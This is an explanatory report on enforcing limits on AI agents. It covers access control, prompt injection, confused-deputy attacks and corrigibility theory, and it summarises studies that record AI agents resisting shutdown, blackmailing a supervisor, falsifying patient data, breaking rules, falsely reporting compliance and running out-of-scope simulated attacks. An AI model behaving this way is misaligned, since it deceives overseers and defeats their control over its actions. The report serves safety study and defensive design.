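# Hard limits for AI agents: data access, prohibited actions, escalation and shutdown

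## Agents with goals, bounded tools, and what makes a limit hard

An AI agent is a computer program that receives an objective in ordinary language and chooses its own sequence of actions to reach it. Companies use agents to write software, process invoices, answer customers and look after servers. An agent can take steps that nobody foresaw or approved, but the organisation that put it to work, its deployer, remains responsible for the outcome. The deployer therefore has to set limits before giving the agent a goal: which data and accounts it can reach, what it may never do, when a person has to decide, and how to stop it. Any limit can appear to work while everything goes well. A limit is hard if something other than the agent enforces it, so that it holds even when the agent is mistaken, manipulated or unwilling.

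### The parts of an agent and the loop they run in

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a statistical system trained on huge amounts of text to take in text and produce more. A model on its own cannot open a file or pay a bill. It needs a harness, the software that connects it to instructions, tools and a place to run. Tools are the operations the harness offers, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or calling a payment service. Memory holds notes and results from earlier work. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof that the agent is allowed access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security officers, warns that a harness alone does not isolate the agent from the rest of the machine. Isolation depends on the environment the agent runs in and the controls around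 it.

The harness gathers the goal, the instructions and everything seen so far into one text and passes it to the model. The model replies with a proposed action, and the harness carries it out, using whatever credentials the action needs, and adds the result to the text. This loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find every mention of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. This request leads to searches, retrievals and a write to the disk, in an order that no programmer specified.

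In this loop, the model only proposes actions and another program carries them out, so anyone who wants to limit the agent can put a check between the two. But whatever a tool returns goes into the same text as the deployer's instructions, so a web page or an email can change what the agent does next. Security researchers call it prompt injection when somebody plants text for that purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that prompt injection can't be cleanly separated from normal operation, since an agent has to follow directions in a tool's documentation to use the tool at all.

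### One invoice, processed three ways

A bounded tool performs a fixed operation when somebody calls it, and stops when the input falls outside its rules. OpenAI compares how a human employee, conventional software of this kind and an agent process an invoice. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor's record, then decides whether to go ahead or ask. The software applies its validation and payment rules. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses its tools and adapts when information is missing. On a routine invoice, all three reach the same result.

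Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing needs it. The employee recognises a new commitment and escalates, passing the decision to somebody with the authority to make it. The software stops because none of its rules covers a renewal. The agent may infer that renewing serves its task and try to pay. The vendor may well be approved and the amount within the ceiling, so each component involved can permit the payment. But renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody gave the agent authority to do.

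The software stops at a subscription renewal because the renewal doesn't match its fixed rule, and it would stop at any other document that didn't match. Nobody designed it to catch subscriptions, but its narrowness still protects the company. Companies want agents because agents carry on where a fixed rule would halt, so an agent lacks this protection and the deployer has to build a replacement. OpenAI proposes giving the agent authority that covers only its task and adding an approval step that the agent doesn't control. Routine invoices then go through, while a new commitment waits for a person to approve it.

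A company may not need an agent for repetitive work, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). CISA (2026), one of the American partners, announced it on 1 May. The guidance advises organisations to consider alternatives, including dropping a low-value process, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. OpenAI's guide is clearly meant for agents that do more than this, since its examples involve payments, customer records and private code.

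### What a goal leaves unsaid

An agent's goal usually covers only one of the things its deployer wants. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. Because security updates require reboots, which take the system offline, the agent might disable the updates. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent meets an objective as worded but defeats its purpose.

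If updates require one ten-minute reboot a month, disabling them raises uptime by about 0.02 percentage points and leaves open every vulnerability they would have fixed. No administrator would accept that trade-off. But the goal includes only uptime, so by that measure any gain in uptime, however small, outweighs any loss of security.

Agents built on language models are rarely this literal. Their training has taught them much of what people ordinarily want, and many would probably leave the updates alone. But the example shows which way a goal pushes an agent, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect that pressure to do more damage where the task is ambiguous and nobody clearly enforces the boundaries.

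In August 2026, an Australian man asked an assistant running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to get him into a gym class. It booked classes further ahead than the gym allows and, without being asked, removed another customer from a waiting list. He told it to undo the removal, but it could not. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) quotes the agent's message that he had moved from fourth place to third. The story rests on the user's own account, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice the day after the story broke, linking the case to specification gaming.

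Engadget's reporter wondered whether the man should have asked for a class without any hacking and without anyone losing a place. Those two exclusions are easy to add after reading about the case, but hard to think of beforehand. The gym had its own rules, but according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*, the website displayed them to members and the underlying system did not enforce them. Unenforced rules restrain only those who read them and choose to comply.

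### Access without authority

The gym's system accepted the cancellation, and under an older definition of "authorize" that would almost settle whether the cancellation was permitted. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines the word as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is whoever or whatever holds the grant and is accountable for its use. Under this definition, any principal that has access is authorised.

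Treating access as permission does little harm when access is granted to people or to bounded tools. A clerk who holds the password to the payment system knows that it does not entitle her to buy a car with company money, and a payroll program with the same password has no operation for buying one. An agent has the program's speed and something like the clerk's range of action, but no employment contract or fear of dismissal, so its access can no longer be treated as permission. OpenAI states that a valid credential lets an agent into a system without authorising everything it might do there, and that connecting a tool does not authorise every operation the tool exposes.

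The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of an organisation that wants an agent to install security patches on company devices, and gives it broad permission to write anywhere in the file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions cover deleting the logs, even though the employee has no right to order this and it has nothing to do with patching. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges gets to act for them. The audit trail then records a trusted agent doing something its permissions allow, which can delay discovery.

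One remedy is to limit access to what the task requires, but Christodorescu and colleagues show why this is harder for an agent than for an ordinary application. A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare that list with the code. A user gives an agent its task in a sentence, and the permissions it needs can change with each request. If a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project that the work is done, the agent should be able to open that page and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs permission to read the page but not to write on it. A person or program has to work out new permissions each time, and by then the agent's working text may already contain material from strangers.

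### The reference monitor

The classical account of what makes a limit hard comes from a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence at the time was to keep outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's conclusion that this was no longer enough, because a legitimate user who could write and run any program might be malicious. Whatever controlled the running of programs therefore had to confine each one to the data and other programs that an outside authority had allowed. An agent that may be mistaken or manipulated poses much the same problem as the malicious user.

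The panel built on the idea of a reference monitor, which controls access using a table. The table has a row for every subject (a user or a program) and a column for every object (a file, a device, another program). Each cell lists what that subject may do with that object: read it, write to it, run it, or nothing. Whenever a program tries to use an object, the monitor looks up the cell and allows or refuses the request. An invoice agent's row might let it read purchase orders and pay invoices that match one, but give it no access to contracts.

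Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the lookup. It must be tamper-proof, because a check gives no protection if its target can alter it. The system must invoke it every time, and any programs that can skip it become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

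He then checked a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against the list. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the list either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Several teams had also already broken into the system, so it was not protected against tampering.

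The same test applies to limits on agents. One example is a rule that an agent may not pay out more than £10,000. If the rule is in the agent's instructions, the model it is meant to restrain has to apply it. If it is in a settings file that the agent can edit, it fails because the agent can tamper with it. A check inside the payment tool is better, but if the agent also has a browser signed in to the bank, some payments can bypass the check. A few lines in the payment service's own code can meet all three requirements, because the agent cannot change them and every payment passes through them. OpenAI similarly advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

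A hard limit can still be wrong, because the monitor enforces the table as written. If the table allows payments to that vendor up to that amount, the subscription renewal goes through. Anderson noted that the scheme also depends on reliable identification of users, physical security, safe communications and working hardware.

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a university course in computer security. One of them, economy of mechanism, repeats Anderson's demand for smallness and adds a reason. A design error that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. People have to find it by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which works only if the mechanism is small. Three of the other principles matter most for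 limiting agents.

Least privilege means every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. It limits the damage from accidents and errors (what security teams call the blast radius) and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. The patching agent that could delete firewall logs had far more privileges than its job required.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" recommends suspicion of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a modern case in which a customer-support agent's system checks permissions only once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result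 after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* offers *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*

A shop's emergency exit is an everyday example of a limit: outsiders cannot come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden, because mistakes are then more likely to be noticed. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a faulty one that lists exclusions lets something through, and perhaps nobody notices. The case for this principle is stronger still with agents, because a list of forbidden actions has to anticipate the agent's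 choices and so has the same problem as goals.

### From written instruction to enforcement

Deployers also have softer controls, and the Five Eyes guidance recommends nearly all of them together. These controls can be ranked by how much each depends on a model behaving well.

The softest limit is a written instruction, a sentence in the agent's text that tells it what not to do. An instruction takes almost no effort to write and can express anything that language can. But everything else in that text can also influence the agent, and the agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. OpenAI's guide calls instructions alone "a weak defense". In its example, a coding agent fixing a bug finds text in the project's files directing it to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The guide relies on the project's own policies to block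 those changes, and on permissions that let the agent propose a fix but not merge it.

Trained behaviour goes deeper because the developer adjusts the model itself until it tends to refuse certain actions. The model keeps this tendency without being reminded. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that if a developer trains a model never to do something, the "never" holds with some probability, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. Nobody can prove that it holds for an untested input.

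A deployer can also set a second model to review what the first one proposes. The reviewer has not spent hours pursuing the goal, and it can catch oddities that no rule describes. But because it is also a model, planted text that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a reference monitor of this type that correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests, and observe that attackers can exploit the remaining one per cent. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half at 69 attempts and reaches 63 per cent at 100. Software can make a hundred attempts very quickly. Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer may refuse the same request every time, and an attacker who searches for weak spots will succeed more often than one who guesses at random.

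The hardest limits use deterministic enforcement. Examples are a payment ceiling in the payment service, a network rule that blocks unapproved destinations, and a policy engine, which is a program outside the model that allows or denies each proposed action by written rules. The same request under the same rules gets the same answer, however persuasive the text that led to it. OpenAI says a reviewing model may flag ambiguity and recommend escalation, but advisory checks like this should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

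The softer means are still useful because fixed rules handle meaning poorly. No simple rule can determine whether renewing a subscription is part of processing invoices. However, a rule can block any payment that lacks a matching purchase order and send it to a person. This replaces a judgement with a check that takes only a few lines of code, but some harmless payments will have to wait for approval.

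Such a rule also has to be applied at a point where the system can recognise a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle with agents that operate a browser through clicks and keystrokes, because a rule about clicks contains no information about what a click will do. They describe a system, ceLLMate, that applies rules to the messages between browser and website, where the action can be identified. It needs information from the website's operators, and deriving the right rules from a plain-language task remains an open research problem. A deployer without such a system can still set a cruder hard limit by not giving the agent the login.

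## Limits that depend on the agent's compliance

A written prohibition and an order to stop each take one sentence, but they work only if the agent complies. Since 2025 several teams have measured how often agents do. The theoretical work began about ten years ago, when researchers started asking whether a machine that pursues a goal has any reason to let people switch it off. Their answers help explain some of the later measurements.

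### When an agent gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the question as a game between a human and a robot. The robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. It tries to do what is best for her but is unsure of U, which may be negative. It can carry out the plan without asking, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields zero, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

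If the human always judges correctly, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every loss replaced by zero. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average with losses included. Waiting is never worth less than acting at once or switching off, and it is worth more than both if the robot believes the plan could turn out either well or badly.

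Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

| The agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| Ask a judge who never errs | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Ask a judge who errs a quarter of the time | 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 | 6.25 |

A perfect judge adds 2, the expected loss she prevents. A judge who errs a quarter of the time still prevents most of that loss, but she also blocks a quarter of the good plans, which loses more value than she saves. With an error rate of e, asking is worth 9 − 11e and not asking is worth 7, so the incentive to ask disappears once e passes 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

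That threshold depends on how sure the agent is. If the plan is good with probability 0.99, acting without asking yields an expected 9.7 and deferring to a perfect judge yields 9.9, so the agent has no reason to ask a judge who errs 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot that is certain of the plan's value, deferring is optimal only if the human never errs. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. A similar calculation applies to an agent with an overworked reviewer, except that the agent's confidence may be misplaced.

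The example uses a flat error rate for simplicity. The original paper assumes that the human errs less often as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption as unrealistic and shows that, for any pattern of belief and error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

All of this concerns a robot designed to serve the human and to treat her decision as evidence about what she values. A robot that treats shutdown as a random event gains nothing by leaving the switch alone. Nobody has shown that a language model weighs its options in either of these ways. The game identifies conditions that favour deference, but a deployer can't use it to predict whether a particular agent will defer.

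### The shutdown problem

A year earlier, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered an agent with a fixed goal that its programmers may have specified wrongly. They wanted a goal function under which the agent shuts down when somebody presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work. One obvious design gives the agent its normal reward until somebody presses the button, and a separate reward for shutting down after that. The difficulty is deciding how large the shutdown reward should be.

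Suppose an agent's normal work is worth 10 and its programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent can change that probability to 0.1 or 0.9 by influencing them, but doing so reduces the value of its work to 9. If shutting down is worth 2, leaving the programmers alone has an expected value of 6, while discouraging them from pressing the button has an expected value of 8.3. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving them alone yields 15 and encouraging them to press it yields 18.9. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with too large a shutdown reward might do harm on purpose so that someone shuts it down. If shutting down is worth 10, the same as normal work, leaving the programmers alone yields 10 and influencing them yields 9.1 or 9.9, so the agent has no incentive to interfere.

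The agent is then indifferent to the button, so it has no particular reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They also rejected penalties, because a penalty for deceiving the programmers gives the agent a reason to look for forms of deception that the definition doesn't cover.

They also thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a sufficiently capable one might get past restrictions that looked solid. This objection also applies to hard limits. But the advice is for developers, who can shape what a model tends to do, while a deployer can only change the system around it.

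Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such results show as much as people think. He examines a later theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which says that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. What the dog prefers to do when left alone doesn't determine what he does when given a request. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so the models may well behave like the dog, but that has to be tested.

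### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruption without reasoning about a shutdown button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which lowers the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors. The person only meant to protect it from the rain, but the interruptions changed its task.

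Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns, so that it eventually acts as if it will never be interrupted again. In their method, the stop signal temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action instead of appearing as an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it, so an action forced by the operator does not distort the estimate. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that actually followed, and it must be modified before it can be proved safely interruptible.

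The proof requires the agent to explore its surroundings thoroughly, which constant interruption would prevent. A press of the button must therefore take effect only with some probability at first, rising towards certainty over time. Few deployers would accept a stop button that sometimes fails in the first weeks.

Most language-model agents don't update their weights during a job, so stopping one doesn't train it to avoid being stopped later. The result matters more to the developer during training. But a language model can read that a shutdown is coming, and this alone may change what it does next.

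### Telling a language model to shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested this on thirteen models. According to Thorstad, each model had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through it was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

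These models had not been told to accept the shutdown, and they had an unfinished task. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Clearer wording that covered the case where shutdown interferes with the task left Grok 4's rate at 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when Grok 4 was told that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

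*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues found most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though this standing text ranks above anything the user types. *The Law of Stop* concludes that an instruction, however firmly phrased, is one more consideration for the model to weigh.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers unclear instructions as an alternative explanation. The company's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. In 1,000 runs with no advance warning, the model complied in 7 per cent. When warned that it must accept the shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent. Its written reasoning suggested that it didn't know which of two orders took precedence, so the team told it that shutdown came before the maths and explained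 how to comply. Compliance rose to 100 per cent. It stayed there when the team added that a newer model would replace this one, although a model trying to preserve itself ought to have resisted. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models in that setting, but weaker evidence that clear wording solves the problem. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well when the team tried them in its own environment. A run of 1,000 successes is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. One reader objected under the post that people can probably patch any single unwanted behaviour with an instruction, but are unlikely to cover them all this way in the long run. The reader added that the models may still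 recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but give explicit instructions more weight for now. A member of the team replied that reasoning about the task is enough to explain the results, without any general drive.

The dispute matters less for deployers than for theory, because an agent that keeps working after a stop order has failed to stop even if it only misread its instructions. The dispute does affect which fix to try first. Telling the agent explicitly that a stop order outranks its task takes little effort, and it removed nearly all the resistance in most of the models tested.

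Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models under more pressure. In the best-known scenario, which Thorstad recounts, a Claude 4 model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor intended to shut it down, and blackmailed him. Anthropic then added explicit prohibitions to the prompt, but the harmful behaviour continued. Thorstad warns against reading too much into such experiments, and points out that nothing in Palisade's maths task could have caused significant harm.

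Some deployers may want one model to supervise another. Fortune (2026) reports University of California tests in which models acted to preserve other models, a behaviour the researchers call peer preservation. The researchers suggest the models may be reproducing patterns in human writing, where people protect one another. The cause is unsettled, but it would be rash to give a model sole authority to shut down another.

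### Telling an agent what it may not do

Agents are rarely ordered to stop, but they face prohibitions every day, usually while they have a target to reach. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach its target only by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, but the database holds only 30 eligible patients, so an agent that follows the rules misses the quota. One model falsified the lab results of the other 25 patients in the database and described this as correcting data errors.

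Li and colleagues ran every scenario twice, once with an order to reach the target and once with the target described only as desirable. Four models graded each run, and a median score of 3 or more out of 5 counted as an intentional violation. In the revised study, which covers twelve models, the violation rate ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 per cent. Grok 4.20 still violated a rule in 56.4 per cent of the runs with the softer wording.

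Ignorance of the rules explains few of these violations. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, seven of the eleven that had committed any recognised at least 82 per cent of them as unethical. Newer versions do not reliably do better. The violation rate fell in five of nine product families and rose in four, and the two clearest changes were increases, from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and from 40 to 62.8 per cent between Grok 4.1 and 4.20. Deployers therefore have to retest an agent after an upgrade.

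Security testing is a stricter example, because a tester's contract states which systems are in scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) set agents 30 tasks, each with and without a stated scope. Automatic checks found violations in 4.4 to 32.2 per cent of the runs with a scope, depending on the model. A judge that read the full records found 331 more, which raised the estimates to between 13.3 and 65.6 per cent. Automatic checks alone may therefore miss many violations. Skill at the tasks also varied separately from compliance with the scope, so a deployer can't infer one from the other.

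### Rules the agent has to find

In these tests the agents mostly received their rules along with the task. In a company, many rules are in a procedure manual or on the screen of a payment tool. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures what difference this makes. It uses seven fictional organisations with staff lists, internal documents and work tools, and 97 scenarios in which the agent can't complete its task without breaking a rule. The user has left and the approvers are away, so an agent that respects the rule must stop before finishing and report. In one version the user states the rule in the request, and in another the same rule appears only in a document that the task points to.

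Agents running on twelve open models broke rules stated by the user in 4.7 per cent of runs and rules in documents in 32.2 per cent. When Lee and colleagues instructed the agents to see the task through and sent up to six automatic reminders to continue, the rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent. Models differed widely under these conditions. GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1 per cent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 per cent. The study included no proprietary models.

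In 98.3 per cent of the document violations under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of the 98 cases that a judging model examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Lee and colleagues think that agents give more weight to text that arrives as an instruction. If so, a defence against prompt injection may be part of the cause. Developers teach models to distrust orders in documents and web pages, which may also lead the models to give less weight to a company's own rules. The experiment doesn't test this conjecture.

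Many deployers tell their agents to keep going until the job is finished, because an agent that stops at every obstacle is of little use. Half of the additional violations came before any reminder, when only the opening instructions had told the agent to finish. So an instruction meant to make an agent more diligent can also make it more likely to violate its limits.

The deployer also can't count on agents to report their violations afterwards. In a sample of 178 violations that occurred only under persistence, agents falsely claimed compliance in 60 final reports and disclosed the violation in 67. In the other 51, they described the action without calling it a violation, or left it out. In one case, an agent submitted a regulatory return without the finance chief's signature and reported that he had approved it.

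### How a long job can lose an instruction

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. On a long job, the accumulated text outgrows the window and the harness has to shorten it, usually by having a model summarize the earlier part. The summary keeps what seems important at the time, so it may drop an instruction not to touch a certain database if that instruction looks irrelevant, even though it will matter when the agent later reaches the database.

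Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to consider whether compression could remove important constraints on agents, and to repeat critical instructions where necessary. The interim guidance also tells them not to rely on prompting alone.

When a harness shortens a long conversation, it can preserve the agent's goal better than its rules. In Lee and colleagues' study, the harness summarised the conversation when it grew too long, but always kept the first message, which held the task, word for word. Any rule in that message was kept too, whereas a rule from a document might survive only in the summary. Other harnesses may treat the first message differently, so a deployer should find out what its own harness keeps.

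However, forgetting probably explains little of Lee and colleagues' results. A typical persistent run used about 934,000 tokens (word fragments) of input over 40 model calls, or roughly 23,000 per call, which isn't long by current standards. Most of the agents in the judged sample had also written the rule down. Although repeating an instruction protects against forgetting it, it doesn't help when an agent remembers the rule and decides that the user's goal matters more.

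### What trained prohibitions add

A prohibition that the developer trains into the model can't drop out of a summary, because it isn't in the text being summarized. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes a few hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, which no instruction or argument is meant to override. Despite their name, these constraints depend on the model to apply them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who gives them, so that a user can't cancel the rules that OpenAI sets.

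Li and colleagues gave every model the same scenarios and got violation rates from zero to more than 60 per cent, which suggests that training matters a great deal. They recommend teaching models to exclude any plan that breaks a rule, instead of treating a violation as a penalty to weigh against the reward for finishing. A penalty deters an agent only until the reward is large enough.

But a developer can train only for prohibitions that make sense for all its customers, such as not helping to build weapons or being wary of deleting data. Rules specific to one company, such as requiring two signatures on payments above £5,000 or putting the finance database off limits this week, reach the agent as text. The agent can fail to follow them, as it can with any written instruction.

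### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that, in realistic browsing and workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions, including making unauthorised transactions, losing data and circumventing controls. It also finds Astra more robust to prompt injection. These are OpenAI's own tests, but they cover the kind of work most deployers want agents to do.

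Outside evaluations are less favourable. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's reading of OpenAI's system card, says that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

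AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous security work, switched off. Ordinary customers use the model with more protection and for different work, so they shouldn't expect a rate of 29.2 per cent. But AISI's figures don't contradict OpenAI's, because a model can behave better in an office and worse in a security exercise. AISI's rate also counts completed attacks, so it rises with skill as well as willingness. Astra's higher rate may reflect greater skill, greater willingness, or both.

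Unclear boundaries can contribute too. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents in UK AISI's July 2026 runs on the live internet how they could and could not use their internet access.

OpenAI has treated poor compliance as a reason to withhold a model. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Deployers usually have less information than OpenAI had when it made that decision.

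### From a test rate to a deployment rate

Li and colleagues state that their benchmark does not support estimates of how often incidents occur in deployment. Each of their scenarios contains a conflict between the target and a rule, and most real tasks contain none. A benchmark estimates only how often the agent breaks the rule when there is a conflict. The expected number of violations is that rate multiplied by the number of tasks and the share of tasks that contain a conflict.

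Suppose a company's agent processes 10,000 invoices a month, and one in 500, or 20 a month, can't go through without breaking a rule. An agent that breaks the rule in a quarter of those cases causes five violations a month, and one that does so in 1 per cent of them causes one every five months. The company may accept either rate if each violation is a misfiled document, but not if a single violation could empty an account.

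The last factor can vary widely between similar tasks. Li and colleagues compared two scenarios in which the agent checks experimental data against a statistical threshold and writes a report, with nearly the same actions available in each. Models manipulated the data in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal. The difference has no obvious explanation, so a company whose tasks resemble neither scenario has little basis for choosing a number between the two.

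Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Google DeepMind found that in 33 per cent of the runs where Gemini did not immediately comply with the shutdown, the model questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share rose to 89 per cent when the model had been warned in advance. Such suspicion can inflate the violation rate if the model treats the rule as a puzzle to solve, or lower it if the model behaves well because it believes it is being watched.

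Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios, but their 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate extends to 8.81 per cent. More scenarios would narrow that range, but only for conflicts like those in the test. A deployer can use such results to choose between models and to check whether an upgrade has made compliance worse. If an action must never happen, however, the deployer needs to know that its rate is zero even in untested situations, which no benchmark can show.

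## Deciding the limits before assigning the goal

No test can show that an agent will always comply, so its deployer has to work out in advance what the agent could do if it didn't. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent would read customers' orders and could issue one refund a second, each of up to $100. The shop's managers have several decisions to make before assigning that goal, and the early ones can make the later ones much easier.

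### Whether to use an agent, and how freely

Many of the shop's refunds don't need an agent. When warehouse staff scan a returned parcel, a bounded tool can refund the price. An agent is useful for messages that somebody has to interpret, such as a complaint that a lamp arrived cracked or that half an order never turned up. If the agent handles only those messages, it needs access to far fewer orders.

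The managers then decide how much the agent may do without a person. Britain's NCSC puts this question before any technical control in its interim advice, dated 20 August 2026 by Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports that the advice distinguishes three arrangements. A human in the loop approves actions before they happen, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and when the human is out of the loop, nobody reviews the work. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that the more freely an agent acts, the more damage a mistake or an attack can do, and the stronger the controls have to be.

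Speed can turn the second arrangement into the third. If a supervisor needs twenty seconds to understand a case, the refund agent can pay out twenty more refunds while she reads. She is formally on the loop, but in practice she finds out afterwards. The NCSC warned in May that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The shop therefore needs to slow the agent down or limit what it can do between reviews.

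### Three measures of what could go wrong

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have taken effect. The maximum completed effect is the worst thing the agent can finish doing before a person or system independent of it has to make a decision.

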